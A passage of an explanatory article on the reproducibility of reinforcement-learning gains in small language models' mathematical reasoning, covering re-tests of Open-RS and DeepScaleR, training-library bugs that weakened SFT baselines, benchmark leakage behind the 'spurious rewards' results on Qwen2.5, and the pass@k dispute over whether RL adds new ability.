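Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-tested a larger group of published models on six benchmarks, adding AIME 2025 and two longer tests, Minerva and OlympiadBench. They ran AIME and AMC ten times and the longer tests three times, with settings tuned for each model.

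When re-tested, Open-RS3 averaged 29.7% on AIME 2024, one point above R1-Distill. The score originally reported was 46.7%, or 14 correct answers out of 30. Dang and Ngo's AIME and AMC scores for their own models all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers, which suggests single runs, although Hochlehnert and colleagues list 32 answers per question for these models. The reported score is almost four standard deviations above the re-tested average, so a lucky seed probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The choice of which training checkpoint to report, or a difference in hardware or settings, may also have contributed.

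The baseline had a problem too. Dang and Ngo tested their own models with one software package but copied the scores of R1-Distill and other rivals from earlier publications. On OlympiadBench they compared their 52.4% for Open-RS1 with a published 43.3% for R1-Distill, an apparent gain of nine points on a test with 675 questions. In the re-test, R1-Distill itself scored 52.4%. Averaging the five tests that the two papers share shows how much of each gain depended on the baseline:

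| Model | Average reported by Dang and Ngo (gain over R1-Distill) | Average in the re-test (gain over R1-Distill) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | 48.9 | 53.6 |
| Open-RS1 | 53.0 (+4.1) | 54.5 (+0.9) |
| Open-RS2 | 55.7 (+6.8) | 54.3 (+0.7) |
| Open-RS3 | 56.3 (+7.4) | 52.7 (−0.9) |
| STILL-3 | 51.6 (+2.7) | 55.5 (+1.9) |
| DeepScaleR | 57.0 (+8.1) | 57.5 (+3.9) |

Open-RS1 scored higher in the re-test than its developers had reported, but its gain over R1-Distill mostly disappeared because R1-Distill's score rose by more. Prediction noise gives the re-tested gains a standard error of about 0.7 points, so none of the Open-RS gains is distinguishable from zero.

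DeepScaleR, from another group, kept about half of its gain. It averaged 37.0% on AIME 2024 over ten runs, 8.3 points above R1-Distill, and that lead is about three times its standard error from prediction noise. It also led by 8.0 points on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues call DeepScaleR's improvement robust and significant, although they write in one caption that the improvements on AIME 2024 fall "entirely within the variance range" of R1-Distill. The caption is true of single runs, since an unmodified R1-Distill could reach 37.0% with a lucky seed, but ten-run averages vary much less. The finding that reinforcement learning added nothing measurable to R1-Distill therefore holds for most of the models they tested, but not all.

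Two other models, STILL-3 and FastCuRL, gained less on the newer exam than on the older one. STILL-3's lead over R1-Distill fell from 6.0 points on AIME 2024 to 1.7 on AIME 2025, and FastCuRL's fell from 7.6 to 4.7. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret such drops as *overfitting*, meaning that training improved performance more on familiar tests than on mathematics in general. The evidence for these two models is suggestive, but each exam has only 30 questions.

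Reinforcement learning did more for models that had not already learned from R1. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, from 64.3% to as much as 79.4% on MATH-500, a gain far outside the noise, but Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. The clearest success was Open-Reasoner-Zero, which another group trained from the more general Qwen2.5-7B. It scored 15.7% on AIME 2025, against 0% for its base model and 7.3% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. The paper says Open-Reasoner-Zero beat the instruction-tuned model on every benchmark, but the paper's results show it behind on Minerva, by 31.6% to 34.9%.

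Gains from *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, held up better. OpenThinker, which was trained on R1's solutions, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025, while the instruction-tuned model it started from scored 12.3% and 7.3%. The comparison with reinforcement learning isn't quite fair, because R1-Distill had already been trained on R1's solutions before further reinforcement learning was applied, while OpenThinker's starting model had not.

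### Two bugs in the standard baseline

A year later, a second group found a different reason for apparent progress. Developers usually train reasoning models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then reinforcement learning. In 2025, several groups proposed *mixed-policy* methods, which combine the two. This was sensible because reinforcement learning teaches a model little about problems it never solves, and an expert's solutions to those problems could help. Many of the papers reported that their methods outperformed the usual sequence.

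*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the reported advantage of mixed-policy methods to two faults in the software researchers had used for the SFT baseline.

The more serious fault was in DeepSpeed, an open-source library for training large models. A batch of training examples often does not fit into a GPU's memory, so the software divides it into *micro-batches*. It calculates how the model should change based on each one, adds up these changes (the *gradients*), and then updates the model once. To save memory, DeepSpeed can run the update on the computer's main processor instead of the GPU. In that setting, it dropped the gradients from every micro-batch except the first. If a researcher had divided 64 examples into eight micro-batches of eight, only eight examples would have influenced the update. Training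 continued without an error message and produced a working but weaker model.

The other fault was in OpenRLHF, a training package that uses DeepSpeed. SFT should give every token in the solutions equal weight. OpenRLHF instead averaged the error within each group of examples and then averaged the group averages. Suppose one group has 100 tokens with an average error of 2, and another has 900 tokens with an average error of 1. The correct average is 1.1, but OpenRLHF's method gives 1.5 because each token in the small group counts nine times as much as one in the large group.

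Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without each fault, running each combination three times, and averaged the scores on five mathematics tests and one general knowledge test. The average was 48.3 with both faults present, 49.1 with only the averaging fault corrected, 53.4 with only the DeepSpeed fault corrected, and 54.0 with both corrected. Training with separate software that had neither fault gave 53.8, which is good evidence that the corrections were right.

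The mixed-policy methods ran on that separate software, so the DeepSpeed fault lowered only the baseline scores they were compared against. On the same six tests, the published scores of one such method, LUFFY, average 52.7, which is 4.4 points above the faulty baseline and 1.3 points below the corrected one, with no reinforcement learning applied to the baseline.

| Training method (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) | Average on six mathematics tests |
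|---|---|
| SFT, corrected | 52.2 |
| SFT, then 50 steps of reinforcement learning | 55.6 |
| SFT, then 500 steps of reinforcement learning | 57.0 |
| SRFT (mixed-policy, as published) | 53.2 |
| HPT (mixed-policy, as published) | 52.7 |
| Prefix-RFT (mixed-policy, as published) | 51.8 |
| LUFFY (mixed-policy, as published) | 50.1 |
| LUFFY (rerun by Limozin and colleagues) | 46.3 |
| ReLIFT (mixed-policy, rerun by Limozin and colleagues) | 48.8 |

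The 50-step version also needed less computation than LUFFY or ReLIFT. On Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained on less mathematics, the corrected standard method averaged 43.7 on five tests, while the best mixed-policy method averaged 21.5.

SRFT's baseline was weak because of a low learning rate rather than a bug. The SRFT researchers set the rate ten times lower than the other groups did, so their SFT model learned less from the same solutions. When Limozin and colleagues used the other groups' settings, SRFT's lead over plain SFT on a mixed set of tests shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1. SRFT still had the highest average on three tests outside mathematics, at 62.5 against 59.9 for the corrected standard method.

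The 3.8-point margin over SRFT in mathematics calls for some caution because Limozin and colleagues did not rerun SRFT. Their rerun of LUFFY scored 3.8 points below its published result, so a difference between laboratories can be as large as the margin. Their budget allowed only one run each of LUFFY and ReLIFT, and they could not confirm which SFT settings the ReLIFT and HPT researchers had used. The large gap on Llama is harder to dismiss, although three of the five rival scores there come from papers that used a different prompt format. Mixed-policy training might still help a model that has first had proper SFT, but none of the papers tested this.

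### Small models and frontier laboratories

These are academic results, mostly in mathematics and mostly on models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They do not show that noise explains the gains reported by frontier laboratories, which train much larger models with far more computation. A gain of 40 points on several long tests would remain after every correction described here.

DeepSeek's experiments suggest that scale and starting point matter. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model did much better after distillation than after large-scale reinforcement learning alone. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the model, lists the AIME 2024 scores as 72.6% with distillation and 47.0% with reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek also found that an older 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained with reinforcement learning scored well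 above its instruction-tuned version. The re-tests also don't settle whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. That dispute centers on pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct.

The same calculation applies to models of any size. A frontier model that solves 95% of AIME-level problems still has a standard error of about 4 points on a 30-question exam. Under-reported baseline scores also affected papers that trained models on random rewards.

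### The five questions

The developers claimed that certain kinds of training made small models better at mathematics. Outsiders checked the finished models by running them many times under the same conditions, and checked the mixed-policy methods by fixing the baseline and retraining it.

Almost anyone could do the first check. Hochlehnert and colleagues used single rented GPUs and published their code and the models' answers. They give no total cost, but re-testing one small model would cost roughly $11. Their schedule requires about 5,300 answers per model, which would take about six hours if answers average 8,000 tokens and the GPU generates 2,000 tokens a second. Dang and Ngo's cost estimates imply a price of about $1.90 an hour for a similar GPU. Checking a training method costs much more because somebody has to repeat the training. Dang and Ngo put the cost of training DeepScaleR at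 $3,629, and Limozin and colleagues used 16 high-end GPUs on a Swiss national supercomputer.

The correction to Open-RS came about a month after the paper appeared in March 2025, but a version with a 2026 copyright notice still claims 46.7% and a win over o1-preview. The DeepSpeed fault lasted about a year and a half. It entered the code in September 2024 through *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, a change meant to repair the same part of the program. According to *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, the eventual repair, somebody had already pointed out the problem in a comment on the original change. The code was public throughout, but several groups published comparisons that relied on it before anyone traced the consequences.

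Open-RS no longer showed a measurable gain, DeepScaleR kept about half of its average gain, and Open-Reasoner-Zero still scored well above its base model. The mixed-policy methods no longer outperformed the standard sequence on mathematics.

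## Qwen2.5, leaked mathematics tests and training on random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points even when a coin toss decided which answers earned a reward. Correct rewards raised the score of this Alibaba base model, which the mixed-policy papers also used, by 29.1 points (28.8 in an earlier version of the paper). A coin toss carries no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from it. If random rewards produce most of the gain that correct ones do, a rising score on this test is weak evidence that a new training method works.

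### The experiment and its first explanation

Shao and colleagues trained the model on a large set of mathematics problems separate from MATH-500 and changed only the rule for giving rewards from run to run. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | Which answers earned it | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | those that matched the answer key | 29.1 |
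| Majority vote | those that matched the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | those that matched a wrong answer the model often gave | 24.1 |
| Random | about half of all answers, picked by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | those that put any final answer in a box, as the prompt asked | 13.8 |

The effect mostly disappeared outside the Qwen family. OLMo models, whose training data is public, and Meta's Llama models gained little from random or incorrect rewards, and some got worse.

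The first explanation concerned habits the models already had. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers. It couldn't run the code, so it predicted what the code would print. For the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), for example, it wrote a few lines of code, gave their output as 10.816653826391969, and correctly answered 3√13. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% when they didn't. Training on random rewards gradually raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Averaged across all the rewards, 58.3% of the gain came from problems on which the model switched from prose to code.

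Forcing the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, while the same sentence cut one Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. When Shao and colleagues gave the format reward only to answers without Python, it no longer improved the model's score. But rewarding incorrect answers raised the MATH-500 score as much with that restriction as without it, so code can't be the whole explanation.

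### How a GRPO update works

The training method was *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which many RLVR papers use. One round goes as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem. Suppose there are four.
2. A program gives each answer a reward *r* of 1 or 0.
3. GRPO converts each reward into an *advantage*, *A* = (*r* − group mean) / (group standard deviation). If one answer of the four is correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
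4. The software raises the probability of every token in the answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in the others. All tokens in an answer share one advantage, so a mistaken step in a correct answer becomes more likely too.
5. It usually makes several such adjustments before the model writes new answers, and a rule called *clipping* limits how far they go.

Let *ρ* be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. GRPO tries to increase the average of

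min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *A*),

where "clip" holds *ρ* between the two limits and *ε* is often 0.2. A token that began at 0.5 therefore gets no further push upwards once it passes 0.6 in a rewarded answer, and no further push downwards once it drops below 0.4 in a penalised one.

### How a random reward can still shift a model

Random rewards are as likely to raise a token's probability as to lower it. Without clipping, these changes cancel on average, although a single training run can still drift by chance.

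Clipping upsets this balance. When a token's probability rises above 1.2 times its old value, clipping removes the upward push from answers with a positive advantage but keeps the downward push from answers with a negative one, so the average push is down, towards the old value. When the probability falls below 0.8 times its old value, clipping removes only the downward push, so the average push is up, again towards the old value.

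Likely tokens can be pulled back up totheir starting probability but not back down. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) gives the example of a token that starts at a probability of 0.85. The downward pull would begin above 1.2 × 0.85, or 1.02, which no probability can reach, while the upward pull begins whenever the token falls below 0.68. A token that starts at 0.5 can cross both of its limits and gains nothing on average. Random rewards can thus make a model's likely outputs even more likely, which raises its score if those outputs tend to be correct.

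Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested how much the effect of random rewards depends on the algorithm by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them with four algorithms. The score stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, which don't clip and follow the average effect of the reward more faithfully. It moved considerably with GRPO and PPO, which both clip, and GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. They then used GRPO to train a policy to choose between two options with equal average rewards, a task without any language or reasoning. The policy drifted towards whichever option had been more likely at the start.

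Shao and colleagues got a similar result when they turned clipping off in three ways. None of the three runs reproduced the gain within 650 training steps, although other unclipped runs rose or fell by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found the opposite with the same model, whose score sometimes fell with clipping and often rose without it. They also found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and calculated that the unclipped part of an update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

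That calculation compares only the size of the pushes, not their direction. Random pushes mostly cancel, so their total grows as √*n* over *n* updates, while the total of pushes in a constant direction grows as *n*. If every clipping push had the same direction, the smaller clipping effect would catch up after about 17², or 289, updates. Both groups saw unstable training, so a few runs from each may not show the average effect. The algorithm clearly matters, but it is still unclear whether clipping is responsible.

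### Starting scores that were too low

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu questioned whether the gains were as large as they looked. They examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including three that rewarded a model for its own confidence, one that trained a model on a single example, and *Spurious Rewards*. Most of the papers reported scores for the untrained model that were well below those in Alibaba's own releases or in the re-test by Hochlehnert and colleagues. In quite a few cases, even the trained model's score was lower than the one the untrained model got when tested properly. Chandak and colleagues suspected mundane causes, such as a wrongly formatted prompt, a grading program that missed correct answers, a poorly chosen temperature, or an output limit too short for the working.

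*Spurious Rewards* reports a starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, about 15 points below the 64.3% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured. With the higher score as the baseline, the gain from training on correct rewards shrinks from 29.1 points to 14.2, and the gain from random rewards from 21.4 to 6.5. The model trained on format rewards scores 1.1 points below that baseline.

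This subtraction is rough, because Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not rerun the trained models, whose scores might also have risen with better settings. They also admit that it isn't entirely fair to compare the two scores when Qwen was given worked examples in its prompt and the trained model was not. Their comparison shows that the reported gains are unreliable, but not that the true gains were zero. Still, if a better prompt can raise a score as much as training does, a higher score after training is poor evidence that the training improved the model's reasoning.

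Shao's team took up the problem in a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*. The team found that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. It beat every serious prompt the team tried and did nearly as well as training on random rewards. The team also says its training results held up across several prompts.

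Wu and colleagues traced the low starting score in their own replication to the chat template, a set of markers that separates the user's words from the model's. The base model had never been trained on the template, and its score dropped sharply when they used it. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score the model got without the template. That could explain why almost any reward helped, but it doesn't explain why random rewards helped Qwen and eventually harmed Llama in the same replication.

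### Completing questions from memory

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had been trained on the test questions. To check, they cut each question short and had the model complete it. Given only "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is", the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word, "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power?", and correctly answered 7. Given the same opening, Llama wrote a different question, about divisors.

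The table gives the percentage of questions that each model completed exactly after seeing the first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the Qwen2.5 models, its score was 2.0%.

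Skill at mathematics can't tell a model how the rest of a question was worded, and the drop to zero on the newer tests rules out the possibility that Qwen is just good at guessing. This is strong evidence that Qwen's training data included MATH-500 questions, probably with solutions. Wu and colleagues obtained this evidence without seeing any of that data. A low result is less informative, because a model that read a paraphrased question might fail to reproduce the original wording.

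However, the leak alone does not explain the gain from random rewards. Qwen might have memorised the test and also have useful habits that random rewards strengthen. Shao and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which a model that only recalled stored answers could not do. But it stopped using code when they retold a problem with a different story.

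### Freshly generated arithmetic

To separate memory from skill, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic problems, and called the resulting test RandomCalculation. Each problem is an expression of up to 20 steps that combines whole numbers from 0 to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. Because the expressions are random, they could not have been in Qwen's training data.

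Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and tested it on another 300, once with 5-step expressions and once with 10-step ones. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable, and the slight gains on 5-step problems faded on 10-step ones. When they rewarded only wrong answers, performance collapsed. They concluded that the gains on MATH-500 came from leakage, not from Qwen's skill at mathematics.

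The conclusion is stronger than the experiment allows, because the new test removed the leak but changed several other things too. One is the reward. The answers are long decimals that the model almost never gets exactly right, so a reward of 1 or 0 would have taught it little. Wu and colleagues instead gave partial credit. If *a* is the model's answer, *b* the correct one, and *δ* a tiny number that prevents division by zero, the reward is

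1 − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*| / (|*b*| + *δ*), 1).

If the correct answer is 8586.00036544592, an answer of 8586 earns a reward of 0.9998. The correct reward in this experiment therefore gave the model much more information than the correct reward on MATH-500 did, while the random reward still gave it none.

The task also differs from competition problems, which usually require finding an approach, such as writing a short program. A model can improve on those by choosing its best approach more often, whereas long arithmetic mostly requires getting each step right. Wu and colleagues also report that the untrained model typically gives tokens in 10-step problems a probability of about 0.5, where, by their account, clipping provides no upward push. If so, random rewards should fail on these problems whether or not the questions had leaked. To rule out skill as the cause,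 the experiment needed unleaked problems on which Qwen was already confident and usually right.

AIME 2025 is the same kind of competition as AIME 2024, but it appeared after the models' training data ended. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, rewards other than correct ones changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This difference fits the leakage explanation, though scores on such short exams are noisy.

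### Gains without a known leak

A different group, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), looked in *Mirage or Method?* for cases that the leakage explanation would rule out. They proposed that random rewards work when a model is already good at a task, as measured by pass@k. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and logic puzzles, then tested them on benchmarks including KOR-Bench, which is designed to test reasoning with little dependence on prior knowledge. Neither model could supply the missing text of any truncated question from KOR-Bench's Operation section.

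Random rewards nevertheless raised Qwen's score on that section from 27.2% to 53.6%, and Llama's from 60.4% to 69.2%. Correct rewards raised Qwen's score to 82.4% and Llama's to 76.0%. On ciphers and other puzzles where both models had started weak, random rewards either barely raised scores or lowered them.

These results are the best evidence that the effect does not require leakage, particularly because it appeared in a Llama model. But 27.2% may be another low starting score. Untrained Qwen scored 46.0% when the researchers took its most common answer from 16 attempts at each Operation question, so training that only made its answers more consistent could account for much of the rise to 53.6%. The proposed rule also has exceptions. Incorrect rewards lowered Qwen's score by 4.4 points on a section where *Mirage or Method?* rates the model as strong, and random rewards raised its score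 by 8.7 points on a set of puzzles where it was weak.

Chen and colleagues also argue that a model's strength matters more than leakage. Their main example is a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Random rewards without clipping raised its MATH-500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before the updates grew out of control and the score fell sharply. This extends the effect beyond Qwen, but it is weak evidence about leakage, because Chen and colleagues report signs of MATH-500 contamination in both the base Llama model and DeepSeek-R1. Their comparison with the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is more useful. That model was probably trained on the test problems too but did not make similar gains, which suggests that leakage alone is not sufficient.

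Chen and colleagues' mathematical argument explains less than they claim. If *n* of *G* answers are correct, accurate rewards would give the correct answers a combined push of *n*(*G* − *n*)/*G*, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. They show that random rewards reduce this push by an average of *n*(*G* − *n*)/*G*, which leaves an average push of zero whether the model is strong or weak. The variance of the reduction, *n*(*G* − *n*)/(4*G*), does depend on the model's strength. With 16 answers, it is 1 when eight are correct and 0.23 when 15 are. This helps to explain why strong models train more smoothly on random rewards, but not why their scores go up.

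### Evidence from inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, examined what changes inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They first measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. If a model gives every token in an answer a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives each one 0.1, the perplexity is 10. As they trained Qwen on incorrect rewards, its perplexity fell on the correct answers to MATH-500 questions but rose on the full text of questions and answers. On LiveMathBench, perplexity stayed high throughout. In Llama and OLMo, it rose for both answers and full text. One would expect this pattern if training had made stored answers easier to retrieve while damaging the model's general command of language.

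They then copied internal signals from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, and counted how many correct answers this restored. Signals from layers up to the 20th restored many, but those from the 21st restored far fewer. Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger recall of a memorised answer and that later layers adapt to it. They also report that strengthening or weakening particular components in these layers raises or lowers performance on contaminated tests.

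The weak point is how they chose the questions, because they treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. The model could also have met that condition by learning to format its answer correctly or to solve the question with code. Their choice of tests raises a similar problem. Scores changed most on MATH-500 and MinervaMath, but Wu and colleagues had found almost no sign that Qwen remembered MinervaMath. Memory probably accounts for part of the gain on MATH-500, but this evidence doesn't show how much.

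Shao and colleagues left the mechanism open in the first version of their paper. In the abstract of their February 2026 revision, they attribute the effect to clipping, which strengthens habits from earlier training, and say that random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The ICML conference version of *Spurious Rewards* advises researchers to test new methods on several families of models and to include a run with spurious rewards as a control. If a method beats the untrained model but not this control, the improvement is not evidence that its reward works.

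### The five questions

Shao and colleagues claimed that random rewards could raise a model's mathematics score by 21.4 points, and presented this as a warning about other papers' gains on Qwen. Other researchers compared the starting score with independent measurements, tested whether the model remembered the questions, trained it on new problems, and tried other algorithms and models.

Anyone with suitable hardware could run these checks, because Alibaba had released the models for download. The memory test needed the fewest resources, just the questions and a few hours of running the model. But only Alibaba could search the training data to confirm the leak.

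Wu and colleagues published their evidence of leakage in July 2025, a month after the *Spurious Rewards* preprint. MATH, the source of the MATH-500 questions, had been public since 2021, and a 2024 study had already found signs of leaked benchmarks in earlier Qwen models, yet researchers kept using Qwen2.5 and MATH-500 to test new training methods. They found it easier to reproduce the higher score than to explain it, and still disputed the cause in 2026 although they all had the model, the questions and the answer key.

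Measured from the independently obtained starting score, the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 points to about 6.5, and Shao and colleagues no longer regard any of it as a real improvement in ability. Correct rewards still had a lead of about 14 points on MATH-500 and also worked on new arithmetic problems, although researchers disagree about whether they teach a model anything new or only make its existing abilities more reliable.

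## The dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds new reasoning ability

Reinforcement learning with correct rewards can make a model much more accurate, and outside researchers have reproduced some of the larger gains. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to solve problems that used to be beyond it or only makes it more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally. Those who hold the second view say that training *elicits* ability rather than creating it. Forecasts of AI progress depend partly on who is right, because a model that only becomes more consistent will eventually run out of room to improve.

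### What pass@k measures

The dispute is mostly about *pass@k*, a model's chance of solving a problem at least once in *k* tries. If each answer is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *k* answers fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model's pass@k on a test is the average over the problems, and pass@1 is its ordinary accuracy.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts. Its chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) is 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%. If training makes the model ten times as reliable, raising its success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) from 5% to 50%, pass@64 rises by less than four percentage points.

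Pass@k can even fall while accuracy rises. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on a single try, and training raises that chance to 50% on 90 of them but cuts it to zero on the other ten. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but the trained model's pass@k can never exceed 90%, and the base model overtakes it at 45 tries.

In practice nobody knows *p*, so researchers sample *n* answers, where *n* is at least *k*, and count the correct ones, *c*. The usual estimate, from a 2021 paper on models that write code, is

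1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* answers picked from the *n* are all wrong. For example, if one answer in ten is correct, 126 of the 252 possible sets of five leave it out, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Putting the observed rate of 0.1 into the earlier formula gives only 41%. That shortcut is too low on average, while the estimate above is *unbiased*, meaning that over many repetitions it averages out to the true value.

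### Base models catch up with more tries

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for elicitation by comparing models before and after RLVR. In mathematics, it compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B with versions that another group had trained with GRPO. The six tests ranged from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to AIME 2024.

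The trained models did better when each model had one try. As the number of tries, *k*, grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every test. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at *k* = 128. Two other trained models began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 and still lost the lead. Yue and colleagues report the same pattern in programming and visual reasoning. They conclude that current RLVR makes models find correct answers more efficiently but doesn't extend their reasoning ability beyond the base model's. Distillation from a stronger model, however, enabled models to solve problems that the base model couldn't. The paper was a Best Paper runner-up at NeurIPS.

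*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in two of Alibaba's newer Qwen3 models. It sampled 512 answers to each of the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@128 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
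| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 58.1 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 28.3 | 50.1 | 57.4 | 60.6 | 66.8 |

On these problems, the base models caught up with the trained models but barely overtook them. At 256 tries, the larger base model led by about two problems. This supports the claim that training added no coverage on these problems, but not the stronger claim that it reduced coverage.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's solutions, and so could have written them itself. But they measured this with perplexity, which averages over all the tokens in a solution. A solution can be predictable on average and still depend on a few choices that the base model would rarely make.

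*What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested this by running the smaller base model and its trained version side by side. The base model wrote the text except where the two models preferred different next tokens, which happened at about 4% of positions. There, the software used the trained model's choice. This mixture recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain in pass@1. At 256 tries it solved 67.5% of the problems, significantly more than the trained model, although its lead over the base model could be due to chance.

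Training had therefore given the model useful preferences, even though its own pass@256 had not improved, possibly because its answers had become too alike. Sixteen answers from the trained model had 3.2 distinct openings on average, compared with 15.6 for the base model. Zhang, Lu and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that this loss of variety caused the difference.

### Whether the base model is guessing

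With hundreds of tries, a model may reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 16 random guesses would almost certainly include it.

Yue and colleagues therefore read each model's working on the problems it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had valid working for five of six, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. In programming, guessing is hardly possible because an answer must pass a set of tests.

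So guessing probably doesn't explain the overall result, but the AIME check covers too few problems to show how much guessing contributes on hard tests. Checking the written reasoning also can't rule out memorization, because a base model could reproduce valid reasoning from a solution in its training data. Qwen2.5's training data probably included solutions to many MATH-500 problems.

### Matching the trained model by searching

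If reinforcement learning only makes good answers easier to find, a better search of the base model's answers should produce the same improvement. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with one to 16 tries per problem, using several search methods that included branching into different continuations and resampling parts of an answer.

Sun and colleagues first compared Qwen2.5-7B with its trained version on MATH-500, using the same sampling method for both. With up to four tries, the base model didn't match the trained one under any of 24 methods. It matched or beat the trained model under two methods with eight tries and under 13 methods with 16 tries. When they could choose a different method for the base model, its range of scores included the trained model's score at every number of tries.

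With so many methods to choose from, some match is likely by chance. Sun and colleagues therefore looked for a simple rule relating the tries that the two models need:

*N*(base) ≈ *α* × *N*(trained)^*β*.

For instance, if *α* were 4 and *β* were 0.5, the base model would need four tries to match one try by the trained model, but only 16 tries to match 16. The fitted rule predicted the trained model's scores with an average error of 3.4 points on Qwen2.5-7B, and 3.3 to 4.9 points on models added later.

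That is good evidence that much of the gain on such tests is efficiency, but an error of three to five points could hide a modest new ability. Equal scores also don't mean that the two models solved the same problems. Search did less well in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, where a method that favours answers to which the base model assigns the highest probability scored 9.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling and 23.1% for the trained model.

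### Training on problems beyond the base model

Ordinary RLVR might not teach a model to solve new problems, because the model rarely produces a correct answer to learn from. If every answer in a GRPO group is wrong, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that group. With eight answers per group and a 1% success rate, only about 8% of groups contain both right and wrong answers.

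*ProRL* (2025) is the usual counterexample to Yue and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning adds no coverage. According to Sun and colleagues, it reports that prolonged reinforcement learning helped on tasks the base model failed even with many tries. If so, Yue and colleagues' finding may apply only to shorter runs.

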